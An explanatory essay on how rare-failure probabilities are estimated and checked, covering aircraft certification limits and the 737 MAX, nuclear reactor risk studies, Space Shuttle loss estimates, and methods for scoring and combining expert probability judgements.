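The class works as a hazard weight, since a catastrophic condition has to be 10,000 times rarer than a major one. The weights are coarse because a failure that kills two people has the same probability limit as one that kills 300. The line between the top two classes is also unclear. The FAA proposed that a "small number" of deaths should mean one, but dropped the definition after Boeing, Airbus and others objected. It still accepts that manufacturers draw the line differently for aircraft of different sizes.

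The deadliest recent case of a failure assigned to the wrong severity class involved the Boeing 737 MAX. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down automatically when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The original MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

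Boeing had classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise the problem and promptly counter it. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the nose-down movement but not the sensor fault behind it, so its test pilots didn't face the other alerts that the fault produced on the accident flights, including a control column that shook to warn of a stall. A US House committee reported in 2020 that federal guidance assumed pilots would react within four seconds. One Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Indonesia's investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but turned out to be incorrect.

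A few seconds of assumed reaction time thus determined whether the allowed rate was 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹ and whether the ban on single failures applied. A design with one sensor can meet the limit for a major failure, but it can't be acceptable for a catastrophic one, however reliable the sensor. FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) already said that single failures should not prevent continued safe flight and landing, but the ban wasn't applied to MCAS because its failure had been put in the wrong class.

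Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors before the aircraft returned to service. The 2024 rule states the single-failure ban explicitly in the US regulation, as EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* already did in Europe. Following a 2020 act of Congress, the FAA also asks manufacturers, in its circular, to document failure modes and pilot response times clearly. Manufacturers must verify that pilots will recognise a failure and can act in time, and consider what happens if the response is late or never comes. These changes are improvements, but once specialists accept the assumed response, it still counts as certain in the calculation.

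### What the service record supports

The FAA says it has kept these values since Concorde because service experience has shown that the safety achieved with fail-safe design and combined qualitative and quantitative guidance "continues to be acceptable". This claim is about the whole method, and the service record is much weaker evidence for the 10⁻⁹ figure itself.

A condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.3 times on average in the 300 million hours of the large fleet described above. If its true rate were ten times higher, the average would be three, and there would still be a 5% chance that it never occurred. Even the entire life of a very successful aircraft type therefore provides barely enough data to distinguish 10⁻⁹ from 10⁻⁸ for any one condition. The total rate of accidents caused by systems is easier to observe, but a total of 10⁻⁷ could come from 20 conditions at 5 × 10⁻⁹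 or from 1,000 at 10⁻¹⁰. No comparable fleet has been certified to a limit of 10⁻⁸, so we also can't measure the effect of the stricter limit by comparing fleets.

Estimates less extreme than one in a billion are easier to test, and at least one was badly wrong. Boeing calculated that a battery on its 787 would emit smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. In early 2013, the NTSB's chair noted that two serious battery events had already occurred in fewer than 100,000 hours, at least 200 times the calculated rate. The NTSB later recommended that manufacturers fully justify the assumptions and data in safety assessments of new technology, and the FAA cites that recommendation among the reasons for its 2024 rule.

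The case for fail-safe design is stronger, partly because the safety of an aircraft that can survive any single failure depends less on accurate estimates of failure rates. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to mistakes in the requirements and hazard analysis, and call the MCAS crashes of the 737 MAX a typical but "egregious" example. Those crashes are also consistent with the case for fail-safe design, since one faulty sensor was enough to start the sequence of events.

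Even so, the record can't separate the effect of fail-safe design from that of better maintenance or pilot training, and fail-safe design has had gaps. The FAA justified its 2024 rule by citing accidents and incidents caused partly by weak standards for hidden failures. Until then, its regulations allowed it to certify an aircraft in which a hidden failure could remove the backup, so that one more failure could cause a crash.

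## Nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle: risk estimates compared with the record

A single aircraft failure condition with a limit of one in a billion hours is too rare to check against experience. Reactor core melts and Space Shuttle losses are less rare. Analysts estimated the total probability of each, and accidents followed, so the estimates can be compared with the record.

### How the 1975 study reached one in 20,000

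The first risk estimate for reactors came from a poll of experts. In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory described an accident that could kill 3,400 people. The experts put its probability at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Atomic Energy Commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

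The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), known as WASH-1400, tried to calculate the probability instead. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) calls it the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. Rasmussen's team analysed two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and used them to represent the 100 reactors that the US expected to have by about 1980. The team used event trees to work out which combinations of failed safety systems would melt the core after an event such as a burst pipe or a loss of grid power. They used fault trees to estimate the probability that each system would fail, then added up the probabilities of all the paths to a meltdown.

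The inputs were of very uneven quality:

- Failure rates for pumps, valves and other parts came from reactor records where these existed, and otherwise from other industries and the military.
- Rates of human error were largely judgement. For the aftermath of a large pipe break, the team assumed a 90% chance of operator error at five minutes, 10% at half an hour and 1% after several hours. Nobody had watched operators deal with such an accident.
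- For shared causes, the team often used a formula. If each of two pumps fails one time in 1,000, both fail one time in a million if they are independent, and one time in 1,000 if they always fail together. Lacking data, the team took the geometric mean of the two, or about one in 32,000.

The estimate was one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or a one-in-200 chance each year of a core melt among 100 reactors. The main report gave an upper bound of about 3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, six times the estimate. In the executive summary's graphs of deaths and property damage, the probabilities had a stated uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction.

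American commercial reactors of this type had by then run for some 200 reactor-years without a core melt. That record alone could rule out only rates above about one in 67 per reactor-year, at 95% confidence. The estimated rate was 300 times lower than that limit, and the difference came from the model.

### What the Lewis review objected to

In 1977 the Commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in 1978 that it couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but that the error bounds were "greatly understated". It blamed thin data, weak statistics and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures. According to *The Reactor Safety Study: The Birth, Death and Rebirth of PRA*, by the agency's historian Thomas Wellock, the reviewers praised the method but called some calculations "indefensible" and complained of the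 executive summary's "soothing tones". The Commission then disavowed that summary.

The complaint about the bounds seems right, because the study obtained them by combining the ranges of the inputs it had listed, so they couldn't include anything it had left out. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, lists several such omissions, among them ageing parts and plants not built as designed. The study did estimate the chance of a reactor vessel failing and dropped it as too small to matter, so WISE is unfair to say it assumed that vessels can't fail.

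The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, disagreed with Lewis about the size of the error. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the study had probably overstated the risk, and at worst had understated it by a factor of less than four.

In March 1979, two months after the Commission's disavowal, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Wellock credits the study with identifying small coolant leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) is more critical. It points out that the control room instruments were too poor for the operators to diagnose the leak,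 and that the study ignored this when it estimated the chance of the core getting no emergency water. Both accounts can be true, because the study included this sequence of failures but gave one step far too low a probability after its analysts missed a reason that step might occur.

### NUREG-1150 asks the experts formally

In 1990 the Commission published a successor, NUREG-1150, which covered five plants, including Surry and Peach Bottom again. It made expert judgement an explicit part of the method. Where neither data nor computer codes settled a question, such as how much pressure builds up when molten fuel breaks out of the reactor vessel, the analysts convened a panel of experts. They trained the experts in stating probabilities, presented the evidence and gave them time to do their own analyses. After a discussion, an interviewer took a probability distribution from each expert separately,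 and the analysts averaged the distributions with equal weights. Unlike the analysts for some later panels, they did not score the experts on questions with known answers.

The results were distributions too. For accidents that start inside the plant, the average estimate of core-damage frequency at Surry was about 4 × 10⁻⁵ per year, close to the 1975 figure. The 90% range spanned a factor of almost 20. At Peach Bottom, the average estimate was 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year.

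WASH-1400 had treated earthquakes as a negligible cause of core melts. NUREG-1150 calculated their contribution twice, using two separate studies of how often strong shaking occurs, both of which relied on expert judgement. For Peach Bottom, the average estimated frequency of core damage from earthquakes was 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ per year using the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory study and 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ using EPRI's. Using Livermore's study, earthquakes were 17 times as likely to damage the core as all causes inside the plant combined, but using EPRI's they were less likely to do so. The choice of earthquake experts therefore changed the result by a factor of 25, more than any plausible correction to the data on pumps and valves would have. Livermore questioned its experts again and lowered its estimates in 1993.

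### Counting core melts

Three accidents at commercial plants have melted most or much of a core: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Benjamin and colleagues divide these by about 15,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, which gives one in 5,000, or four times the 1975 estimate. There has been no core melt since, and the total is now roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Other ways of counting give other answers:

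| What counts | Number | Reactor-years | Rate | Multiple of the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide, to 2014 | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Accidents worldwide, up to Chernobyl | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |
| Fukushima only, to 2014 | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 |
| Accidents worldwide, to 2026 | 3 | about 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 3 |
| Melted cores worldwide, to 2026 | 5 | about 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 5 |
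| Accidents in the US, to 2026 | 1 | about 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |

The tenfold figure is inflated, because a count that stops just after an accident nearly always makes the accident rate look too high. But the table leaves out smaller fuel melts, such as those at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Adding these three would double the worldwide count.

In the Fukushima-only row, Benjamin and colleagues exclude accidents from causes that risk studies of the time didn't cover. They exclude Three Mile Island because of its instruments, and Chernobyl because the operators took wrong actions that no existing analysis had modelled. This is a fair way to judge the numbers the analysts entered but a poor way to judge the total, because people near a reactor are also exposed to the causes the studies left out.

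If the 1975 figure was right, one would expect 0.75 accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, and three or more would happen about 4% of the time. With 20,000 reactor-years, that chance rises to 8%. The figure therefore looks too low as a world average, though three accidents are too few to prove it. WASH-1400 was also never meant to cover a Soviet graphite reactor. For the American reactors it did describe, one would expect 0.25 accidents so far, and the chance of at least one is 22%. The study's upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴ fits every row of the table except the one that stops at Chernobyl. EPRI's limit of a factor of four has held up less well, because the observed rate is about at that limit.

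### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the grid supply to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the site, whose defences were designed for about 6 metres. The water flooded most of the backup diesel generators and the electrical panels, and three reactors melted down.

An invented example shows how a flood like this can make the calculated risk far too low. Suppose a plant loses grid power once in ten years and has two diesels, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If they fail independently, the plant loses all power once in 25,000 years. Now suppose that a wave floods both diesels once in 1,000 years. (The last comparable tsunami on the Fukushima coast was in 869.) The risk is then 25 times higher than calculated, and more reliable diesels would hardly reduce it. A backup that doesn't share their weakness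 to flooding would. At Fukushima, one air-cooled diesel in a higher building kept running and supplied two other reactors, neither of which melted down.

Analysts disagree about whether Fukushima was a missing path. Benjamin and colleagues count it as a known risk, while conceding that others would call it underappreciated. The risk was known at least on paper, because engineers at the plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres there. The damaging error was therefore a wrong value for the height of the worst wave, which did so much harm because every safeguard depended on it. Most risk studies did omit accidents at several reactors at once, because they modelled one reactor at a time. At Fukushima three reactors were failing at once, and explosions at one hampered the crews working on the others.

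Defenders of PRA reply that its purpose is to find weak points, and that its estimate of total risk is a by-product. The history partly supports them. In Wellock's account, the method became useful once nobody needed it to prove that reactors were safe and engineers could use it to make them safer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission combines the calculated probabilities with engineering judgement. But a PRA can rank only the weak points it includes, so omitting an accident path makes both the ranking and the total wrong. Regulators also use the totals. The Commission's benchmark for core damage is one in 10,000 per reactor-year. A plant with a calculated frequency of one in 20,000 meets it, but if the true frequency is four times higher, it is twice the benchmark.

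### One in 100 or one in 100,000

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two orbiters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with seven people aboard. That is one loss in about 68 flights.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly one in 100, while managers put it at one in 100,000. The probability of two or more losses in 135 flights was about 39% by the engineers' estimate and less than one in a million by the managers'.

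Feynman could find no calculation behind the managers' figure. In a 1985 document, NASA argued that because the Shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

The managers could have used the record of earlier rockets. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate slightly below one in 100. Each Shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, so even a failure rate of one in 100 would mean losing one flight in 50. Of the 270 boosters flown, one failed catastrophically. Estimates based on earlier rockets were somewhat too high, but far closer than the managers' estimate.

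Risk estimates for the main engines varied just as widely. NASA's management put the chance that they would cause a failure at one in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers at one in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall center at one in 300, and an independent consultant at one or two in 100. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of those failures in the second half. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one surprise. One engine would take 500 missions to run that long, so he roughly estimated the risk from surprises alone at about one in 500 per engine per mission.

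### The risk of the early flights

After 30 years of flying, NASA recalculated the risk of earlier Shuttle flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied the latest Shuttle PRA, which included the lessons of the two accidents, to the vehicle as it had been at those flights. Benjamin and colleagues give the resulting risk for the first flight as one in 12. A newspaper report quoted on collectSPACE, a space history site, gives slightly higher risks: one in nine for each of the first nine flights and one in ten for each of the next 16, ending with Challenger.

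At those odds, NASA should have expected to lose 2.6 shuttles in the first 25 flights, but it lost one. The chance of losing one or none was about 25%, so the early crews may have been lucky, or the reconstruction, which relies on judgements like the other models, may somewhat overstate the risk.

Benjamin and colleagues then asked how much of this risk an analyst could have calculated at the time. They reduced the risks from the two paths that later killed crews, booster failure and debris striking the heat shield during ascent, to their much lower modern values. This lowered the risk of the first flight from one in 12 to about one in 42, so the two paths accounted for roughly 70% of the original risk. Just before the Challenger flight, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed PRA would have shown.

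The unappreciated paths were therefore the larger error for a careful analyst, but they explain very little of the managers' error. They account for a factor of 3.5, the difference between one in 12 and one in 42. The remaining factor of about 2,400, between one in 42 and one in 100,000, comes from risks that analysts could have estimated and that managers had, in effect, set to almost zero.

### Warnings that counted as evidence of safety

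Both fatal failure paths were already known in the ordinary sense. The Challenger accident began when hot gas escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one booster. *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) lists problems with booster seals on 14 of the 24 earlier flights. On one of them, the gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because a ring in a test had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. Feynman objected that the designers had intended no erosion at all, so any erosion meant that the joint wasn't working as they understood it.

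The officials also had a formula for the erosion, fitted to earlier data. Actual erosion was sometimes twice what the formula predicted, and the formula did not predict whether gas might get past a ring that had barely eroded. It also left out the effect of cold, which stiffens rubber. Three statisticians, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, later used the pre-accident records to model how seal damage varied with temperature. They estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic seal failure on the near-freezing morning of the launch, compared with about 2% at 16 °C, so even an accurate average over all flights would have understated the risk that morning.

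Columbia followed the same pattern. A piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and punched a hole in the wing, and the Shuttle broke up in the heat of re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that debris had damaged the Shuttle on every flight, and that managers believed foam couldn't hurt it. Months before the accident, after a similar loss of foam, NASA had declared the next tank "safe to fly with no new concerns and no added risk", as CBS News reported in *Shuttle Foam Had History Of Problems*.

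It is hard to say whether such a path is missing or has the wrong value, because giving it a value of zero has the same effect as leaving it out. The practical difference is in the remedy. More tests of the main engines would have improved the estimate for the engines but not the one for foam. Reports of damaged heat shields could have corrected the foam estimate if anyone had used them to do so.

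Formal risk studies also left out hazards. After Challenger, the National Research Council told NASA to rely less on qualitative assessment and more on PRA, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. One of the resulting estimates put the risk of losing a shuttle during ascent at one in 248, but didn't count meteoroids and orbital debris. The National Academies reported that these posed a risk of between one in 400 and one in 200, about as large as the ascent risk. By 2009, meteoroids and debris had become the largest single risk in NASA's analysis.

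That analysis, *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, gave a risk of one in 85 per flight, with a 90% range from one in 123 to one in 59. Hamlin and colleagues say this "highly agrees" with the record at the time, two losses in 129 flights. The agreement is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because they wrote the model after both accidents and included the paths that led to them. The model describes the shuttle with the repairs made after Columbia, while the record includes flights of much more dangerous early versions. The analysis also shows the routine kind of error. They judged the old failure probabilities for a cracked turbine wheel in a power unit "unsubstantiated" and replaced them, and the crack moved into the top ten risks.

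### An allowance for what the model leaves out

Flying more missions did not by itself make the Shuttle safer. Hamlin found no appreciable improvement over the first 25 flights, then a drop in risk after each accident, when NASA fixed the cause. In the late 1990s, the total risk rose by about 80% because a change in how NASA applied the foam led to more debris strikes.

Since a new system has no such history, Benjamin and colleagues propose adding a margin to the calculated risk. For a project with mild time pressure and familiar technology, they would assume that unknown and underappreciated risks are about as large as the known ones. The ratio rises to four for a project like the Shuttle, and to as much as nine for a rushed project with very new technology. With a ratio of four, the total risk is five times the calculated risk, so a specification that allows one loss in 1,000 flights requires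 a calculated risk below one in 5,000.

This is better than an unadjusted PRA, which assumes a margin of zero. But the ratios are based on a handful of rocket programmes and vary widely. Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets started at about ten times their known risk, the American Atlas at three times, and Delta, which inherited a design with most of its faults already fixed, at about one. The paper calls the support from reactors anecdotal. Choosing a ratio also requires judging whether the organisation puts cost and schedule ahead of safety. At NASA in 1985, the managers who believed the risk was one in 100,000 would have made that judgement.

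## What tests of expert panels show about elicited probabilities

NUREG-1150 did not test how well each expert stated probabilities. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, had already published a way to do so in the late 1980s. In his method, the classical model, experts answer the study's questions and roughly ten calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know. Analysts have since used the method on subjects from volcanoes to air traffic control, so they now have a record of how well hundreds of experts did.

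*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a panel for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Experts estimated how many of the 11,277 raw ground beef samples that inspectors tested in 2016 contained salmonella. The answer was 200. Each expert gave three numbers that, in their judgment, the true count had a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The first and last numbers form a 90% range.

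Good calibration questions are hard to write. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, advise against almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts do no better on them than other people, and their scores don't predict how well they will do in their own field.

### Scoring one expert

The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert's probabilities are right, the truth falls into these bands with probabilities 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05, so out of ten answers one would expect 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5. Suppose that the actual counts are 2, 3, 2 and 3. The method compares the actual counts *n* with the expected counts *e*:

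*T* = 2 Σ *n* ln(*n*/*e*)

The four terms are 2 ln(2/0.5) = 2.77, 3 ln(3/4.5) = −1.22, 2 ln(2/4.5) = −1.62 and 3 ln(3/0.5) = 5.38. They add up to 5.31, so *T* is 10.6. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least as large as *T*, here about 0.014. Roughly speaking, an expert whose probabilities were right would do at least this badly 1.4% of the time. Five of this expert's ten 90% ranges missed the true value, and no one with that many misses in ten can score higher than about 0.014.

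The score measures the strength of the evidence against the expert, not the size of the errors. If the same expert answered 20 questions with mistakes in the same proportions, the score would drop to about 0.0001. Small differences in scores also mean little. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives an example in which two experts give identical 90% ranges for ten questions. One scores 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions. The other scores 0.39 because four of that expert's middle estimates are exactly right, and the method counts an exact hit as falling in the band below. The paper also shows that the chi-square distribution is a poor approximation with only ten questions.

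An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges so wide that they are useless, so the method also scores information:

*I* = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*)

Here *p* is a band's probability and *r* is the share of the possible answers that the band covers. For a percentage between 0 and 100, an expert who answers 5, 15 and 25 scores 1.22, while one who answers 5, 30 and 80 scores 0.15. The analyst averages these scores over the questions. The result hardly depends on the true answers, so any expert can raise it by giving narrow ranges.

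An expert's weight in the final result is their calibration score times their information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score. According to Colson and Cooke, information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration. An expert with a calibration score of 0.014 and an information score of 1.2 gets about a twelfth of the weight of a colleague whose scores are 0.39 and 0.5.

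### Most experts fail the test

Colson and Cooke looked at 33 panels from 2006 to early 2015. Only 87 of the 320 experts scored above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* updated the analysis to 49 panels and found much the same, with 140 of 530 experts above 0.05.

Credentials don't identify the experts who score well. On a panel about invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine experienced specialists scored from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. Colson and Cooke also cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of each other correlated with seniority and publications but not with performance.

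A low score can come from ranges that are too narrow or from estimates that are consistently too high or too low, so these figures don't show how often the ranges contained the true value. Other studies measured that directly. In an experiment by Alpert and Raiffa, business students gave ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time. The ranges missed it about 40% of the time before training and about 20% after. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) tested epidemiologists and ecologists with a more careful question format, and the experts' 80% ranges contained the true value 68% of the time. Overconfidence is therefore common, but its size depends heavily on who answers and how the analyst asks.

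The classical model's test also makes experts look somewhat worse than they are. It assumes that the calibration questions are independent, but many panels ask about the same quantity in several regions or years. If terrorism surges worldwide, an expert who didn't foresee it gets many answers wrong for one reason. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated perfectly calibrated experts answering 20 strongly related questions, and about 25% of them scored below 0.05 instead of the expected 5%. Calleo then rescored 453 experts from 45 real panels. With the usual method, 75% scored below 0.05. When each panel's questions were counted as half as many independent ones, 53% did, which is still about ten times the share expected from well-calibrated experts.

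### Does it help to weight the better experts?

If experts differ this much, giving more weight to those who perform better should help. In early comparisons, this performance weighting beat equal weighting in 44 of 45 panels, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that those comparisons judged the weights using the same questions and formula that were used to set them.

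A fair test of performance weighting needs questions that were not used to set the weights. The true answers to a study's main questions rarely become known, so researchers set the weights with some of the calibration questions and test them on the rest. Robert Clemen did this in 2008 by leaving out one question at a time, and found no significant advantage for performance weighting. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found an advantage with 28 panels but none with 40.

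Cooke objected that leaving out one question, and predicting it with weights based on the rest, is biased against performance weighting. Suppose that one expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, and that a coin lands heads five times and tails five times. The experts have done equally well, so they get equal weight, and their combined probability of tails is 0.5. If one tail is left out, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, based on the remaining nine tosses. The combined probability of tails then drops to 0.32, although the toss to be predicted is a tail. Leaving out a head lowers the combined probability of heads in the same way. The objection is sound, although the example exaggerates the bias by using two experts who are equally wrong in opposite directions.

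For panels with many questions, Cooke split the questions into halves, and Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) used 80% of the questions to set the experts' weights, and Cooke and colleagues extended that test to 49 panels.

| Test | Comparisons | Performance weighting ahead |
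|---|---|---|
| Clemen, one question left out | 14 | 9 |
| Cooke, halves | 26 | 20 |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, all splits | 62 | 45 |
| Colson and Cooke, 80% splits | 33 | 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues, 80% splits | 49 | 42 |

If the two methods were equally good, the probability of performance weighting being ahead in 26 or more of the 33 panels would be about 0.001. That calculation treats the panels as independent, but six of them evaluated the same grant programme in different US states, and performance weighting was ahead in all six. Counting those six as one panel leaves 21 out of 28, and the probability of a result at least that good is about 0.006, so the advantage is probably real. However, Cooke invented performance weighting and co-wrote both of the tests that used 80% splits.

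The more important reservation is that the tests multiply calibration by information, and performance weighting comes out ahead only on information. In the 49 panels, its average calibration score on new questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. A forecaster may reasonably accept a small loss of calibration in exchange for much narrower ranges. An engineer who needs an upper limit on a failure rate cares more about whether the range contains the true value, and equal weighting did slightly better on that criterion.

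The weights are also unstable. A study of melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, which gives 560 ways to leave out three questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of these splits, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which questions were left out. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

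Cooke and colleagues answer that the differences between experts are too large to be luck. They shuffled the answers to each question among a panel's members 1,000 times, which removes any lasting difference between experts. In 20 of the 49 panels, the real experts' average calibration score was higher than 95% of the shuffled averages. Chance alone would produce two or three such panels. This is good evidence that luck on separate questions can't explain the differences. But shuffling also separates each expert's answers to related questions, so the test doesn't rule out that one lucky opinion made an expert right on many of them.

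Asking experts for ranges reduces error more than the choice of weights does, because ranges let analysts average whole probability distributions instead of single estimates. On the salmonella question, the 48 experts' middle estimates averaged 533, while the middle of their averaged distributions was close to the true value of 200. Over 570 questions, averaging middle estimates gave errors 1.46 times as large as averaging distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as averaging them with performance weights. Performance weighting therefore reduced the error of equal weighting by only about 12%.

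### The IDEA and Sheffield procedures

The classical model says little about discussion between experts. Two other widely used procedures are built around it. IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

1. Each expert privately studies the question and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and a percentage for how likely the truth is to lie in the range. The analyst then rescales the ranges to a common level. If an expert answers 10, 40 and 20 with 60% confidence, the 90% range becomes 5 to 50, because each limit moves 1.5 times as far from the best estimate.
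2. The experts see everyone's answers without names, and discuss the evidence and what the question means. They don't have to agree.
3. Each expert privately gives a second set of answers.
4. The analyst combines these, usually with equal weights.

Hemming and colleagues (2018) tried IDEA with 76 people in eight groups, who predicted 14 quantities for the Great Barrier Reef. The combined answers were almost always better than those of individuals, and answers improved in the second round. Some of that improvement may have come from having a second try, not from the discussion.

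The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed, aims for one distribution that the group accepts:

1. The facilitator gives the experts a summary of the evidence and trains them in stating probabilities.
2. Each expert privately writes down plausible limits, then a middle value, and then values that split each half into equally likely parts.
3. The facilitator shows the resulting distributions, and the experts explain their differences.
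4. The group agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.
5. The facilitator fits a curve to that judgement, shows the group what it implies, and revises it if they object.

The 2020 comparison tested SHELF, the classical model and equal weighting in an elicitation for a clinical trial. All three did better than the individual experts, and SHELF did best. But one trial is little evidence compared with the 49 panels for the classical model. A confident or senior member can also lead a SHELF group to a wrong answer, and the private judgements in step 2 only partly protect against that.

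### Anchoring, wording and splitting questions

In both procedures, experts give the limits before the best estimate to reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number that comes to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number can have this effect. They spun a rigged wheel and asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. When experts estimate a failure rate, the anchor could be last year's estimate or the limit in the specification.

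The wording of a question can also force experts to give answers they don't believe. Hanea and Nane give the example of ten healthy coral reefs, where an expert's middle estimate is that one will become diseased. The expert's 5% value must be lower, so it has to be zero, which would mean a 5% chance of fewer than zero diseased reefs. They recommend trying the questions on one or two specialists who are not on the panel. On the panel described in *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the facilitator told the experts that their best estimate didn't have to be in the middle of the range.

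A PRA splits a hard question into easier parts, but the evidence that splitting improves estimates is mixed. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) found that it made estimates more accurate for extreme and very uncertain quantities, and often less accurate for others. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) found no improvement in accuracy or calibration when people split up questions about probability distributions. The parts an analyst lists also influence the answer. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a fault tree for a car that won't start and asked how often each cause was responsible. When the researchers removed several major branches, the share for "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but it rose only to 14%. This suggests that people who review a fault tree will tend to underestimate whatever it leaves out.

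### One in a million

Almost none of these tests covers probabilities as small as 10⁻⁶. The panels estimated quantities such as counts, prices and percentages. Hanea and Nane note that the classical model has a version for the probabilities of events, but that few studies have used it and it needs many more calibration questions.

Testing an expert's probabilities for rare events would take an impossibly large number of questions. Suppose an expert gives 20 unrelated events a probability of 10⁻⁶ each, and the true probability of each is 10⁻³. There is a 98% chance that none of them happens, so the expert would probably look perfect despite being wrong by a factor of 1,000. Even if the true probability were 1%, the expert would look perfect 82% of the time. A single event would be strong evidence against the expert's figure, but confirming the figure would take about three million cases without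 an event.

Overconfidence of the usual size can make an estimate appear to meet a safety threshold when its upper limit should be well above it. Suppose an expert's middle estimate for a failure probability is 10⁻⁷, with a 90% range of a factor of ten either way. The upper limit just meets a threshold of 10⁻⁶. If this expert's 90% ranges contain the true value only half the time, as in the worked example, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a well-calibrated 90% range would be a factor of about 275 either way. The upper limit would then be 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, or 27 times the threshold. Nobody knows whether experts are more or less overconfident about such small probabilities than about salmonella.

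Analysts can introduce numbers of their own even when recording experts' answers. Experts who think a percentage is tiny often give zero as their 5th percentile, which the method doesn't allow. Hanea and Nane say that analysts then usually add a very small amount, such as 10⁻⁸. This is harmless if the true value is around 1%, but if it is around 10⁻⁶, the analyst has made up the lower end of the expert's range.

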